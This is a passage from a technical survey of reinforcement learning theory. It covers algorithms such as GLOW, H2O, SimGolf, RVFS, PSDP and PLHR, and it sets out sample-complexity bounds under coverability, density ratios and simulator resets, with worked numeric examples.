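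Coverability assumes only that a covering distribution exists. If the learner also has offline data that cover the Bellman errors of every policy, it can run fitted Q-iteration on the offline and online data together instead of searching over a confidence set as GOLF does, with regret of order √T. Such data would already let an offline learner find a good policy.

For MDPs with linear transitions and rewards, Liu and colleagues obtain regret of order d²H²·log T/γ under two conditions. The smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance under some distribution μ must be at least γ, and the learner's remaining uncertainty about the features must vary little across μ. By the design argument, the first condition holds for some γ > 0 whenever the features span the space. Since √T regret is unavoidable for linear bandits in the worst case, the improvement to log T must come from the second condition,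 which depends on the data the algorithm collects.

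## Replacing Bellman completeness with density ratios or simulator resets

GOLF explores successfully when coverability is low and the function class F is complete. Xie and colleagues left open whether it is enough for F to contain Q*. Their analysis uses completeness only in the test that rejects candidate value functions, where it lets GOLF remove the noise from the random next state. The step that extends error bounds from old policies to new ones does not need completeness.

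Two papers from 2024 therefore keep GOLF's optimism but change how it tests candidate value functions. One gives the learner a second function class, which contains density ratios between policies, and the other lets the learner return to states it has already seen.

### Weighted averages in place of squared errors

*Harnessing Density Ratios for Online Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proposes the GLOW algorithm. GLOW tests average Bellman errors, which require only one next state per transition. Errors of opposite sign can cancel in a plain average, so GLOW reweights the old data to resemble the data a new policy would produce.

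Let d̄^t be the average occupancy of the policies played before episode t, and let w = d^π/d̄^t be the density ratio of a new policy π. As with logged data, weighting a Bellman error by w turns its average over the old data into its average under π.

In the environment with rooms L and R, the rival to Q* had errors of −0.4 in L and +0.4 in R, which averaged to zero under old policies that reached both rooms equally often. The policy that plays b and then left has density ratios of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 in L and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 in R. Weighting the old errors by these ratios gives an average of 0.5 × 0.4 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, the rival's average error under this policy.

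The learner does not know these ratios, so GLOW tries all the functions in a class W. Before episode t, it keeps a candidate f if, for every step h and every w in W_h,

the average over the data of [w̃·(f_h(x,a) − r − max over a′ of f_{h+1}(x′,a′)) − α_t·w̃²] ≤ β_t,

where w̃ is a truncated version of w. It then picks the most optimistic remaining candidate and plays its greedy policy, as GOLF does. Q* passes the test with high probability because its Bellman error is zero everywhere, so its weighted average is zero for any weights. The test is one-sided because the regret of an optimistic learner is at most the sum of its candidates' average errors under their own policies, and only overestimates can make that sum large.

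### Why GLOW truncates the ratios

An offline learner with good data has bounded ratios, but an online learner starts with no data, and its early policies may never reach the states that the next policy visits. Suppose the old policies reached some state-action pair once in 10,000 episodes on average, and the new policy always reaches it. The ratio is then 10,000. After 1,000 episodes, there is a 90% chance that the pair has never appeared in the data, in which case the estimate misses the new policy's error there. If the pair has appeared once, the estimate counts its error ten times. If no old policy could reach the pair, the ratio is infinite.

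GLOW therefore replaces w with w̃ = min{w, γt}, where γ is a small constant, so the cap rises as data accumulate. Truncation biases the test in any single episode, but coverability limits the total bias, by the argument used for the burn-in phase in GOLF's proof. The cap affects a pair (x,a) only while its expected number of earlier visits N^t(x,a) is below d^t(x,a)/γ. That threshold is at most C_cov·μ*(x,a)/γ, the burn-in threshold divided by γ, so the total bias at each step of the horizon is at most 2·C_cov/γ over all episodes.

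The term α_t·w̃² allows for noise. Let V be the average of w̃², and let L be the logarithm of |F||W|/δ. The weighted average fluctuates by about √(V·L/t), which is at most α_t·V + L/(4α_t·t). Because the test subtracts α_t·V, a tolerance β_t of order L/(α_t·t) is enough to keep Q*. GLOW sets α_t = 8/(γt), which keeps this tolerance at order γ·L in every episode.

The regret at each step of the horizon thus has three parts. Truncation costs at most 2·C_cov/γ and the tolerance costs about γ·T·L. The penalty costs about C_cov·log T/γ, by the logarithmic sum from GOLF's proof. Setting γ = √(C_cov/(T·L)) balances them, and the regret over H steps is of order

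H·√(C_cov·T·log(|F||W|/δ)),

up to logarithmic factors. This is GOLF's bound with log(|F||W|) in place of log|F|. For H = C_cov = 10, a million episodes, and a million functions in each class, the leading term is about 166,000, compared with 117,500 for GOLF. The cap is then very low at first. It passes 1 only after about 1,700 episodes, and until then the test understates even the errors of a policy that the learner has been playing all along.

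### What the ratio class must contain

The bound above assumes that W contains the ratio of each policy's occupancy to the average occupancy of any sequence of up to T policies. Amortila and colleagues also prove a guarantee under the weaker assumption that W contains the occupancy ratios between pairs of single policies. If w_i is the ratio of π's occupancy to that of the i-th old policy, the ratio of π's occupancy to the old policies' average occupancy is the harmonic mean of the w_i, so the learner can build every mixture ratio from the pairwise ratios. A mixture of T policies requires choosing T functions from W, which multiplies log|W| by T.

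To compensate, GLOW plays each policy K times before it updates the confidence set, with K of order T·log(|F||W|/δ). With T of order H²·C_cov/ε², the total number of trajectories T·K is of order

H⁴·C_cov²·log(|F||W|/δ)/ε⁴.

For H = C_cov = 10, ε = 0.1 and the same class sizes, this is about 2.8 × 10¹¹ trajectories, compared with 2.8 million for mixture ratios. Amortila and colleagues leave open whether single-policy ratios can also give a 1/ε² rate.

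There are at most |F|² pairs of policies, so W would be small if the learner knew the transition probabilities. Because it doesn't, W must include the ratios for every environment the learner considers possible. Adding functions to W never breaks the assumption, whereas enlarging a function class can break completeness. Adding a function to F can still break the assumption, because it introduces a new greedy policy whose ratios W must also contain.

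Exogenous noise can make density ratios hard to represent. In the house with a television, one policy might always play a while another plays a on odd channels and b on even ones, with both then going left. They reach L equally often on odd channels, but on even channels the second policy reaches L only 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22 times as often. Their density ratio in L therefore depends on the channel, so a function of the room alone cannot represent it. This means a class of candidate decoders does not give the learner a suitable W, just as it does not give a complete F.

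### Combining logged and online data

Like GOLF, GLOW has to search its confidence set for the most optimistic function, and no efficient way to do this is known. Amortila and colleagues avoid the search in the hybrid setting, where the learner can act and also has logged data that cover the optimal policy.

The proof for fitted Q-iteration bounds the loss by Bellman errors under π* and under the learner's own policy. Optimism and pessimism each remove one of these terms, but a hybrid learner doesn't have to remove either. The logged data keep the errors under π* small, and if the learner's own policy visits states the data don't cover, running that policy collects the missing data.

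Their procedure, H2O (hybrid-to-offline), turns an offline algorithm into a hybrid one. In round t:

1. Combine the first t logged samples for each step with all the online data collected so far.
2. Run the offline algorithm on the combined data to get a policy π^t.
3. Play π^t once and add the trajectory to the online data.

After T rounds, H2O returns one of its T policies at random. Suppose the offline data from the house with rooms L and R never includes action b, and fitted Q-iteration wrongly extrapolates that b is worth 1. A purely offline learner would return a policy that plays b, whereas H2O plays b during training, reaches R most of the time, and corrects the estimate in the following rounds.

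This works with any offline algorithm whose loss one can bound by a truncated coverage coefficient for π* and for the policy it returns. For a policy π, data distribution μ and n samples, the coefficient is the average of min{d^π/μ, γn} under d^π. Each of the T policies may have poor coverage in its own round, but coverability again limits the total. Let C* be the single-policy concentrability of the logged data. The final loss is then of order

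H·√((C* + C_cov)·ab/T),

up to logarithmic factors, where a and b depend on the offline algorithm. Fitted Q-iteration qualifies if F is complete, as does maximum-likelihood estimation of a model.

HyGLOW is the version of H2O for classes that are not complete. Its offline algorithm looks for the function in F whose largest truncated, weighted Bellman error over W is smallest. This is still a minimax problem, but it has no optimistic search. F must contain Q*, and W must contain ratios whose denominator is an equal mixture of the logged distribution and the average occupancy of the policies played so far. The number of trajectories grows in proportion to (C_cov + C*)·log(|F||W|/δ)/ε². (The dependence on the horizon is unclear. The theorem gives H² for the number of trajectories but H⁴ for the number of rounds, although each round uses one trajectory.)

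The hybrid learner benefits from the logged data themselves, and a value function trained on such data may be no substitute. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline-to-Online Value Adaptation with General Function Approximation*, study a learner that starts from a pretrained Q-function and adapts it over a limited number of episodes. They prove that in the worst case this is no more sample-efficient than learning online from scratch, even if the pretrained function is close to Q*.

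### SimGolf: fresh next states from a simulator

Mhammedi and colleagues still assume that F contains Q* and add no second class. Instead, they give the learner local simulator access, which lets it start a new episode from any state it has already visited, but not from an unseen state. The policy it returns must work without the simulator.

Many training environments are simulators that can be reset to earlier states. Go-Explore, an algorithm that returns to saved states and explores from there, beat the best agents that did not use resets by a wide margin on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards. A learner that plans with a model of the environment can also use resets, since it can run the model from any state any number of times.

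SimGolf, the algorithm of Mhammedi and colleagues, starts each episode as GOLF does, by playing the greedy policy of the most optimistic remaining candidate. It then resets to each pair (x_h, a_h) on the trajectory and draws K new rewards and next states. For each candidate f, it averages the K targets r + max over a′ of f_{h+1}(x′,a′). It keeps f if, at every step h, the sum over episodes of the squared differences between f_h(x_h,a_h) and these averages is at most β.

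The average of K targets estimates the backup directly, so F does not have to contain the backup. The expected squared difference for one pair is

(f_h − 𝒯_h f_{h+1})² + Var(y | x,a)/K,

where y is the target. With K = 1 this is the naive loss, which preferred the rival to Q* in the two-step environment, by 0.101 to 0.125. Only the variance terms shrink as K grows. With K = 2, the expected loss is 0.125/2 = 0.063 for Q* and 0.096 + 0.005/2 = 0.099 for the rival, so two next states per pair already give the right ranking there.

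SimGolf draws far more next states per pair, K of them, because it adds up the losses of N episodes. With total rewards between 0 and 1, the variance of a target is at most 1, so noise adds at most about N/K to the sum for Q*. The tolerance β is a constant times log(HN|F|/δ), and choosing K of order N/β keeps the noise below it. Multiplying the differences from two next states, as Baird proposed, would also give an unbiased estimate. But for Q* each product is pure noise whose size does not shrink, and the sum over N episodes fluctuates by about √N, which would require a much looser test.

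The rest of the analysis follows Xie and colleagues, and N is of order H²·C_cov·β/ε², as for GOLF. Each of the N episodes needs K samples at each of H steps, so the total is H·N·K, or about H·N²/β. Substituting N gives a sample size of order

H⁵·C_cov²·log(|F|/δ)/ε⁴,

up to logarithmic factors. With H = C_cov = 10, ε = 0.1 and a million functions, SimGolf plays about 1.4 million optimistic episodes, the same number as GOLF, and draws about 100,000 next states for each pair it visits. That makes 1.4 × 10¹² samples in total. Resets thus replace completeness at the price of a sample size that is roughly the square of GOLF's.

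This settles the statistical question for exogenous block MDPs if the learner has resets. If a class Φ of candidate decoders includes the true one, the value class built from it contains Q*, and SimGolf does not need that class to be complete. Since C_cov ≤ |S|·A, the sample size is of order

H⁵·|S|³·A³·log|Φ|/ε⁴,

again up to logarithmic factors. With five rooms and four actions, |S|³·A³ is 8,000 whether the television has a thousand programmes or a billion, and the movement between rooms can be random. The simulator does have to restore the programme along with the room. A wrong candidate's values may depend on the programme, so its backup can differ between two visits to the same room. A physical robot that walks back to a room does not get this kind of reset.

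### RVFS and pushforward coverability

SimGolf also chooses optimistically from a confidence set, so its computing time is a problem. Mhammedi and colleagues' second algorithm, RVFS (Recursive Value Function Search), needs only regression and a related convex optimisation over the function class. It works with a class of state-value functions V_h(x), the expected reward from state x onwards. For each step h it keeps an estimate V̂_h, a set of other functions that fit the data about equally well, and a core set of state-action pairs from step h − 1.

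1. Restart from each pair in the core set and follow the current policy, which picks the action with the best reward plus average V̂ at the next state. The simulator provides these averages.
2. At each state reached, check for every action whether the remaining value functions for the next step agree, to within about ε, on the average value of the next state. If they disagree, add the state and action to the core set of that step and refit the value functions from there backwards.
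3. If they always agree, fit V̂_h to the total rewards of new episodes started from the pairs in the core set.

The recursion ends when no check fails at any step. The resulting policy needs access to the simulator to choose its actions, so a final stage trains a policy from a second class to imitate it.

The core sets consist of single state-action pairs, which is why low coverability is not enough for RVFS. To bound how often a check can fail, one needs to know how much the next-state distributions of different pairs can vary. The pushforward coverability coefficient measures this:

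C_push = the smallest value, over distributions μ, of the largest P_h(x′|x,a)/μ_{h+1}(x′) over all steps, pairs (x,a) and next states x′.

C_push is the best value of the pushforward condition that any data could achieve, just as C_cov is the best value of C_conc. The argument that gave C_cov its closed form also gives one for C_push. For each step, take the highest probability of reaching x′ from any single state-action pair and sum over x′; C_push is the largest of these sums. It is at most |S| in a block MDP and at most d in a low-rank MDP. In general, C_cov ≤ A·C_push.

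A small C_cov does not guarantee a small C_push when noise persists. Suppose nature draws a channel uniformly from N values at the start of the episode and never changes it. At every later step, any μ gives some channel a total weight of at most 1/N, but a state with that channel leads to states with the same channel with probability 1, so C_push ≥ N. C_cov does not depend on N. In the house with two rooms and 1,000 channels, C_cov is still 3.4, but the largest transition probabilities for each channel are 0.9 into L and 0.8 into R, so C_push is 1,000 × (0.9 + 0.8) = 1,700.

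RVFS also needs more than Q*-realizability from its function classes. One option is for them to contain the optimal state values and the optimal policy, in an environment where the best action in each state beats all others by a gap Δ. The other is for them to contain the state values of every policy and the policies that improve greedily on them. Under either option, the sample size is of order

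C_push⁸·H²³·A/ε¹³,

up to logarithmic factors. For C_push = H = 10, A = 2 and ε = 0.1 this is about 2 × 10⁴⁴, so the result shows that a polynomial guarantee is possible and says little about practice. Mhammedi and colleagues see RVFS as a theoretical counterpart to Monte Carlo tree search and AlphaZero, which also search from restarted states with learned value functions. Those methods choose what to explore with simple heuristics that do not check whether the value function is still accurate in the states a new policy reaches.

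For exogenous block MDPs, C_push is at most C_exo·|S|·A, where C_exo measures how strongly successive noise states depend on each other:

P(ξ_h = ξ, ξ_{h+1} = ξ′) ≤ C_exo·P(ξ_h = ξ)·P(ξ_{h+1} = ξ′) for all noise states ξ and ξ′.

C_exo is 1 for independent noise and N for a channel that never changes. A television with 1,000 channels that switches to a random channel with probability q at each step has C_exo = 1000·(1 − q) + q. This is about 500 at q = 0.5 and falls to 10 only if the television switches at more than 99% of steps. With many noise states, the condition therefore requires noise that is almost completely redrawn at each step.

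A variant of RVFS removes the gap assumption for these environments. When two actions are almost equally good, small estimation errors can make the greedy policy choose one on odd channels and the other on even ones. The value of such a policy depends on the channel, so a class built from decoders does not contain it. The variant rounds the estimated action values to a grid of width ε, with a random offset drawn once for each step, and breaks ties in a fixed order. Since there are finitely many rooms and actions, with constant probability no relevant value lies close to a rounding boundary, and the policy then takes the same action in every picture of a room. The sample size becomes C_exo⁸·|S|⁸·H³⁶·A⁹/ε²⁶, up to logarithmic factors.

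### Whether realizability and coverability suffice without resets

Both 2024 papers list the original question as open. Mhammedi and colleagues conjecture that, without resets, coverability and Q*-realizability alone are not enough to learn in a polynomial number of episodes. They reason by analogy with offline learning, where concentrability and realizability are not enough. If they are right, SimGolf's guarantee shows that resets make some problems with low coverability exponentially easier.

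The offline hard examples do not prove this. The three-step family of Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues has an enormous number of environments but only two value functions, so an online learner can play the greedy policy of each and keep the better one. A family that is hard online has to rule out this strategy and several others that researchers have proved to work. The table lists what each strategy implies for a family with low C_cov in which learning takes a number of episodes exponential in H.

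| What already works online or with resets | What a hard family therefore needs |
|---|---|
| Playing every candidate's greedy policy | Exponentially many value functions and greedy policies |
| Learning with a realizable class of models, at a cost polynomial in C_cov and log\|M\| | A number of models whose logarithm is exponential in H |
| GOLF | No complete class of moderate size that the learner could know in advance |
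| GLOW | No ratio class of moderate size either |
| OLIVE | A large Bellman rank, which excludes block MDPs with few hidden states |
| Fitting the Bellman error directly when transitions are deterministic | Random transitions |
| SimGolf | Information that only repeated visits to the same state reveal |

*An Incomplete Theory for RL* gives sizes for the first two rows. The family should have about 2^H value functions, so the logarithm of that number is only about H, and about 2^(2^H) models. For H = 20, that is roughly a million value functions, each shared by an enormous number of models. The standard hard examples for online learning with images instead have as many value functions as models, and only the number of policies is small. These examples hide a combination lock behind random pictures, and each way of assigning pictures to hidden states gives a different Q*.

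The last row is also hard to satisfy, because few problems have been proved easy with a simulator and hard without one. The linear environment of Wang, Wang and Kakade is one, but its C_cov is exponentially large. *An Incomplete Theory for RL* names *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) as another possible starting point, although its construction concerns learners that have only a policy class.

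The closest recent progress concerns such learners. Li (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets*, used the language model GPT 5.6 Pro to prove that a policy class containing the optimal policy is not enough for efficient learning, even when the learner can restart from a distribution that covers all policies. The proof uses the combination lock behind random pictures. This construction has as many value functions as models, so the result does not carry over to a small class that contains Q*. As of early December 2026, there was no known proof or refutation of the conjecture for value functions. Recent work on exploration with low coverability, such as *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, still assumes completeness when transitions are random.

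Exogenous block MDPs are a natural place to look for an answer, since their C_cov is small even when their Bellman rank is large. *Learning a Fast Mixing Exogenous Block MDP using a Single Trajectory* (2024) gives an algorithm for them that doesn't need to reset for each episode. Like Predictive Path Elimination, it assumes nearly deterministic transitions between hidden states.

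## Learning with a policy class and no value functions

SimGolf, GLOW and the other algorithms so far all take as input a class F of candidate value functions. When a problem has a simple optimal policy but a complicated value function, it is easier to supply a set of policies Π. In agnostic policy learning, the learner must find a policy π̂ with J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − ε for every π in Π, whether or not Π contains an optimal policy.

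Without further assumptions, the learner can use three simple methods. It can try every policy, which takes on the order of |Π|/ε² episodes, or learn a table of all states, which takes about H·|X|·A/ε². It can also use importance sampling, which means playing uniformly random actions and estimating J(π) from the episodes in which π would have taken the same actions. Such episodes make up a fraction A^−H of the total, so this method needs A^H·log|Π|/ε² episodes. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* cites a lower bound of order min{A^H, |Π|, |X|·A}/ε² for the worst classes, so in general no method can do much better than the best of these three.

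Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, ask how far better access to the environment can help. Besides ordinary episodes, they consider:

- A generative model, which returns a reward and a next state for any state-action pair the learner names.
- The local simulator that SimGolf used, which is limited to states the learner has already visited.
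- μ-resets, which let the learner start an episode at any step h from a state drawn from a distribution μ_h.

For resets, C_conc and C_cov compare the probabilities of states instead of state-action pairs, which lowers them by at most a factor of A.

### Policy Search by Dynamic Programming

The classical algorithm for μ-resets is Policy Search by Dynamic Programming (PSDP), which Bagnell and three co-authors proposed in 2003. It chooses one decision rule per step, starting from the last. At step h:

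1. Draw a state x from μ_h, take a uniformly random action a, and then follow the rules π̂_{h+1}, …, π̂_H chosen so far. Record the total reward v.
2. Repeat this n times. For each π in Π, add up v over the episodes in which π would have taken action a in state x.
3. Let π̂_h be the step-h rule of the policy with the largest sum.

The guarantee assumes policy completeness, which means that for every policy π in Π and every step h, some policy in Π takes an action that maximizes Q_h^π(x,a) in every state x of step h. This implies that Π is realizable, i.e. contains an optimal policy. Adding a policy to Π can break policy completeness, just as adding a function to a value function class can break Bellman completeness.

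To prove the guarantee, one switches from π* to π̂ one step at a time, which gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) = sum over h of E under d_h^π* of [Q_h^π̂(x,π*(x)) − Q_h^π̂(x,π̂(x))].

Replacing the first Q-value by the largest one in the same state can only increase the right-hand side, and it makes every term non-negative. Each average under π* is then at most C_conc times the average under μ_h. By completeness, some rule in Π attains the largest Q-value in all states at once, and PSDP's rule is nearly as good on average over μ_h. The shortfall η is of order √(A·log(H|Π|/δ)/n). The total loss is at most H·C_conc·η, so the number of episodes per step is of order

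n = H²·C_conc²·A·log(H|Π|/δ)/ε².

Fitted Q-iteration needed only the first power of C_conc because regression controls squared errors, so the change of distribution happens inside the square root. With H = C_conc = 10, two actions, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a million policies, the PSDP formula gives about 38 million episodes per step.

### Small errors that multiply

Without completeness, PSDP can fail however much data it has, as in this variant of a two-step example by Krishnamurthy and colleagues. The class Π contains two policies, one that always plays 0 and one that always plays 1. From the start state, action 1 leads to a state worth 1/2 and action 0 to a state worth nothing. In both of these states the second action hardly matters, because action 1 gives only γ more reward than action 0. The distribution μ_1 puts half its weight on the start state and half on a state z in which no real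 episode begins. In z, action 0 leads to a reward of 3/4, while action 1 leads to a reward of 1 if the learner plays 1 again and to no reward otherwise. Always playing 1 is optimal in every state, so Π is realizable. If μ_2 splits its weight equally between the two reachable states, C_conc is 2.

When γ is tiny compared with the noise, PSDP picks 0 for the second step about half the time. When it does, playing 1 at the first step has an average value of (1/2 + 0)/2 = 1/4 over μ_1, and playing 0 has an average value of (0 + 3/4)/2 = 3/8. PSDP therefore plays 0 at the first step too and gets no reward from the real start state. A learner that tried both policies from the start would avoid this mistake.

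The example relies on a state z that no policy reaches. If μ is instead a mixture of occupancies of policies in Π, PSDP succeeds with a realizable class, but its sample size can be as large as C_conc^O(H). Krishnamurthy and colleagues construct environments that force this growth.

The pushforward coefficient C_push, the largest ratio of a one-step transition probability to μ, gives a simple version of the argument. Let e_h be the average loss, over states drawn from μ_h, from following π̂ instead of π* from step h onwards. One rule available at step h is that of π*. Using it leaves only the loss from later steps, and that is at most C_push·e_{h+1}. Hence

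e_h ≤ C_push·e_{h+1} + η.

With C_push = 2 and H = 20, an error of η at each step can grow to about a million times η by step 1. Under completeness, the bound was H·C_conc·η, which is at most 40η. The required sample size grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, so it is hundreds of millions of times larger without completeness.

### The combination lock with rich observations

PSDP also needs μ as an input. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that low coverability alone is not enough for a learner with a policy class and no value functions, even if the class is complete and the learner has a generative model.

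Their environment is a combination lock whose states are hidden. Each step has two hidden states, a good one on the chain and a bad one for the dead end. The learner sees an observation drawn at random from a huge set belonging to the current hidden state, but does not know which observations belong to which state. The class Π consists of the 2^H open-loop policies, each of which plays a fixed sequence of actions regardless of the observations.

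C_cov is 2, half its value for the plain lock, because its definition now leaves out the actions. The policy class is also complete, because a policy that plays the correct action is always a best response. In the good state, the correct action is best if all later actions are correct. In every other case, both actions have value zero.

In ordinary episodes, the learner almost never sees an observation twice and cannot tell when it has left the good chain, so it learns something only by guessing the whole sequence of actions. A generative model would normally let the learner work backward from the last step. It would pick a few observations there, try both actions in each, learn the correct last action from the first reward, and move back one step. The construction prevents this by giving each good state 2^H observations and each bad state 2^(2H). For H = 20, about a million of the trillion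 observations at the last step are good, so 10,000 random picks have a 1% chance of finding one.

By the theorem, any deterministic algorithm that returns a policy from Π within 1/8 of the optimum needs at least 2^Ω(H) samples from the generative model. This is consistent with SimGolf's guarantee, because SimGolf's sample size depends on log|F|, which would be exponential in H here.

### Restarting from a covering distribution

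Now suppose the learner does have μ-resets and μ covers every policy in Π. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that if Π need not contain an optimal policy, the learner can still need exponentially many samples in H, in environments with C_conc = 6.

They add a third kind of hidden state, the distractor, which no episode from the start ever reaches. Correct actions move the learner along a distractor chain, as they do along the good chain, and an incorrect action leads to the bad chain. In the good state at the last step, the correct action gives reward 1 and the other gives 0. In the distractor these rewards are swapped, and in the bad state either action gives reward 1 with probability 1/2. In outline, a reset lands in a good state with probability 1/4, a distractor with probability 1/4 and a bad state with probability 1/2.

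The rewards then give no information about which sequence is correct, so the learner has to guess it from the start state. A fully correct sequence earns 1 from the good state, 0 from the distractor and 1/2 on average from the bad state, for an overall average of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. A sequence that is wrong only at the last step swaps the contributions of the good state and the distractor, so it also averages 1/2. Any other sequence ends in the bad state and again earns 1/2 on average.

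This proof depends on Π being unrealizable, since the best last action differs between distractors and good states and no open-loop policy can play both. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore left open whether a realizable class suffices under μ-resets, and *An Incomplete Theory for RL* guessed that it does not. Li confirmed this in August 2026 with a family of problems in which μ covers all policies, including those outside Π, within a factor of 4.

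Li's environments again have open-loop policies and random observations, with four hidden states per step: good, bad, verifier and neutral. Episodes start in the good state. In the first half of the horizon, a mistake moves the agent from good to bad or from verifier to neutral. In the second half, actions have no effect in the good state, and a mistake in the verifier state leads to bad. The agent never leaves the bad or neutral state. The final reward is 1 in the verifier state, 1/2 in the good and neutral states, and 0 in the bad state. The correct sequence is optimal from every state, so Π is realizable.

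A reset in the first half lands in each of the four states with equal probability. The table shows how the final reward depends on where the learner makes its first mistake.

| State after the reset | Mistake in the first half | Mistake only in the second half | No mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Bad | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Verifier | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Neutral | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If the learner makes any mistake, it sees a reward of 1/2 half the time and 0 otherwise, so it cannot tell from the rewards which half of the episode went wrong. Working backwards from the middle fails because the learner would first have to know the correct actions of the second half. It cannot learn these actions from resets in the second half, because those resets land only in good and bad states, where actions have no effect. With H = 40, the learner has to guess 20 actions correctly, either from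 the start or from a reset in the middle, and the chance of doing so is about one in a million.

The class is not complete. If the later actions contain a mistake, the best action at the middle step is the correct one in the good state and the wrong one in the verifier state.

In the second half, μ gives no weight to verifier or neutral states, which no policy reaches from the start. C_push is therefore infinite. When C_push is bounded, Li shows that a realizable class does help, and that the cost is exponential in √H instead of H. The algorithm, BlockPSDP, splits the horizon into K blocks of L steps and learns a whole block at a time, using importance sampling inside the block. Errors then multiply only at the K − 1 boundaries between blocks, and each block needs a number of episodes proportional to

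A^L·C_push^(2(K−1)).

With L = 1 this is PSDP, and with a single block it is importance sampling over the whole horizon. For H = 100 and A = C_push = 2, the factor is 2^199 for PSDP, 2^100 for a single block, and 2^28 (about 270 million) for ten blocks of ten steps.

Li also proves that √H is the right exponent. In the hard family, the correct policy repeats the same √H actions in each of √H blocks, and decoy states cancel the signal a reset would otherwise give about a single block. The learner sees a difference only if it guesses the rest of the current block and the whole next block. No later block hides the last one, but its signal is scaled down by a factor of 4^√H, so detecting it also takes exponentially many samples.

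### Both kinds of reset in block MDPs

The distractor construction would fail against a learner that could also return to states it has seen. Such a learner could try both last actions repeatedly at one observation, recognise the hidden state from the payoffs, and work backwards. Krishnamurthy and colleagues use the term "hybrid resets" for the combination of μ-resets and a local simulator. For block MDPs with |S| hidden states, they prove that hybrid resets and a bounded C_push suffice for learning with any policy class, realizable or not, without a class of decoders.

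The PLHR algorithm builds a policy emulator, a small table-like MDP in which every policy in Π has nearly the same value as in the real environment. The emulator does not have to reproduce the real transition probabilities, which would take far too many samples to estimate.

1. For each step, draw observations from μ_h to serve as the emulator's states, and estimate their rewards by resetting to them.
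2. Go backwards through the steps. For each emulator state and action, draw several real next observations from the simulator.
3. Match each new observation to emulator states by running test policies from it and comparing the returns with the emulator's predictions. The test policy for a pair of emulator states is the one whose predicted values in the two states differ most.
4. Choose transition probabilities that agree with these matches. Check the next set of test policies with fresh episodes, and if a prediction is wrong, find and correct a faulty transition and resume from that step.
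5. Return the policy in Π with the highest value in the emulator.

Matching observations by test policies takes fewer episodes than comparing them under every policy in Π, which could take A^H episodes. The check in the fourth stage stops the growth of errors in the emulator's values, which could otherwise double at every step backwards.

Two matching observations may come from different hidden states, and a policy may take different actions on them. The transition probabilities must therefore also reproduce how often each policy takes each action within a group of matching observations.

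The number of samples is of order

C_push⁴·|S|²⁴·A³⁰·H³⁹/ε¹⁸,

up to logarithmic factors, one of which is a power of log|Π|. For four hidden states, two actions, H = 10, C_push = 8 and ε = 0.1, this is about 10^84. In a simpler version, with deterministic movement between hidden states and direct access to random observations of each one, the bound is |S|⁵·A²·H⁵/ε², or about 4 × 10^10 for the same values. The theorem shows that completeness is not a fundamental requirement in these environments, but it does not yield a practical method. Krishnamurthy and colleagues left open whether the result extends to low-rank MDPs and whether C_conc can replace C_push.

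### Spanning capacity

Without a reset distribution, one can still restrict the policy class Π. Its spanning capacity C_span is the largest C_cov, here defined over state-action pairs, that Π can have in any MDP with the given states, actions and horizon.

Some deterministic environment always attains the maximum, because replacing a random transition with a move to its most favourable next state never lowers the sum of reachabilities. C_span is therefore the largest number of state-action pairs that policies in Π can reach at one step of a deterministic MDP.

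Suppose the class contains one policy for each state, which plays action 1 in that state and action 0 everywhere else. In a deterministic MDP, always playing 0 produces a single path. At step h, a policy in the class is either still on this path and playing 0, or has played 1 at exactly one of the steps 1 to h. This gives at most h + 1 reachable state-action pairs, so C_span = H + 1 for any number of states. If policies may play 1 in up to ℓ states, for a fixed ℓ, the capacity is of order H^ℓ. The open-loop policies with two actions have C_span = 2^H, because they reach every leaf of a binary tree.

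With a generative model, C_span governs the sample size. According to *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, the number of samples lies between the order of C_span·log(1/δ)/ε² and that of

H·C_span·log(|Π|/δ)/ε².

The lower bound starts from the deterministic MDP that attains C_span and places a random reward at each reachable state-action pair, with a slightly higher mean at one of them. The upper bound uses a method that Kearns and two co-authors proposed in 1999. The learner draws one next state for each state-action pair that policies in Π can reach and uses the same draw for every policy. These draws form a tree with deterministic transitions, so Π reaches at most C_span pairs per step. Each policy's return in the tree is an unbiased estimate of its value, and about log|Π|/ε² trees suffice to evaluate all policies at once.

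For the policies with one deviation, H = 20, 1,000 states per step, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 540,000 samples. A billion states per step would raise this only to 1.1 million. The bound is a worst case over environments, but the combination lock with rich observations shows that a learner cannot always do better in an easier one. There the sample size, like C_span, was exponential in H, although C_cov was 2.

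### Ordinary episodes and the sunflower condition

The same bounds hold for learners with ordinary episodes when transitions are deterministic. When they are random, C_span no longer suffices. For any integer ℓ from 2 to H and suitably small ε, there is a policy class with C_span at most of order H^(4ℓ+2) for which learning takes on the order of

min{1/ε^ℓ, 2^(H/3)}

episodes. The exponent of 1/ε grows with the capacity, so no fixed polynomial in C_span, H and 1/ε can bound the number of episodes. With ε = 2^−√H and ℓ = √H, the learner needs 2^Ω(H) episodes, while C_span is only 2^O(√H·log H).

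In the hard environments, each episode starts in one of 2^(2H) combination locks, chosen at random. In a fraction ε of the locks, following the right policy gives a reward with probability 3/4. In every other case the probability is 1/2, and the observations do not show which locks belong to the fraction ε. A learner that can only run ordinary episodes almost never sees the same lock twice. With a generative model, it could return to one lock until it solved it.

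The policies in this proof's class differ from one another in a large share of the states, so the learner cannot use one policy's episodes to evaluate many others. The sunflower condition excludes such classes. It requires a core of K policies and, for each π in Π, a set of at most D special states. For any stretch of a trajectory in which π would take every action, either a single core policy would also take every action, or some state after the first in the stretch is a special state of π.

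For the policies with one deviation, the core contains the policy that always plays 0 and, for each step, the policy that plays 1 in every state of that step and 0 elsewhere, so K = H + 1. The only special state of each policy is the one where it deviates, so D = 1. A stretch that begins in the special state starts with action 1 and continues with 0, which matches the core policy for that step. A stretch that avoids the special state contains only 0s.

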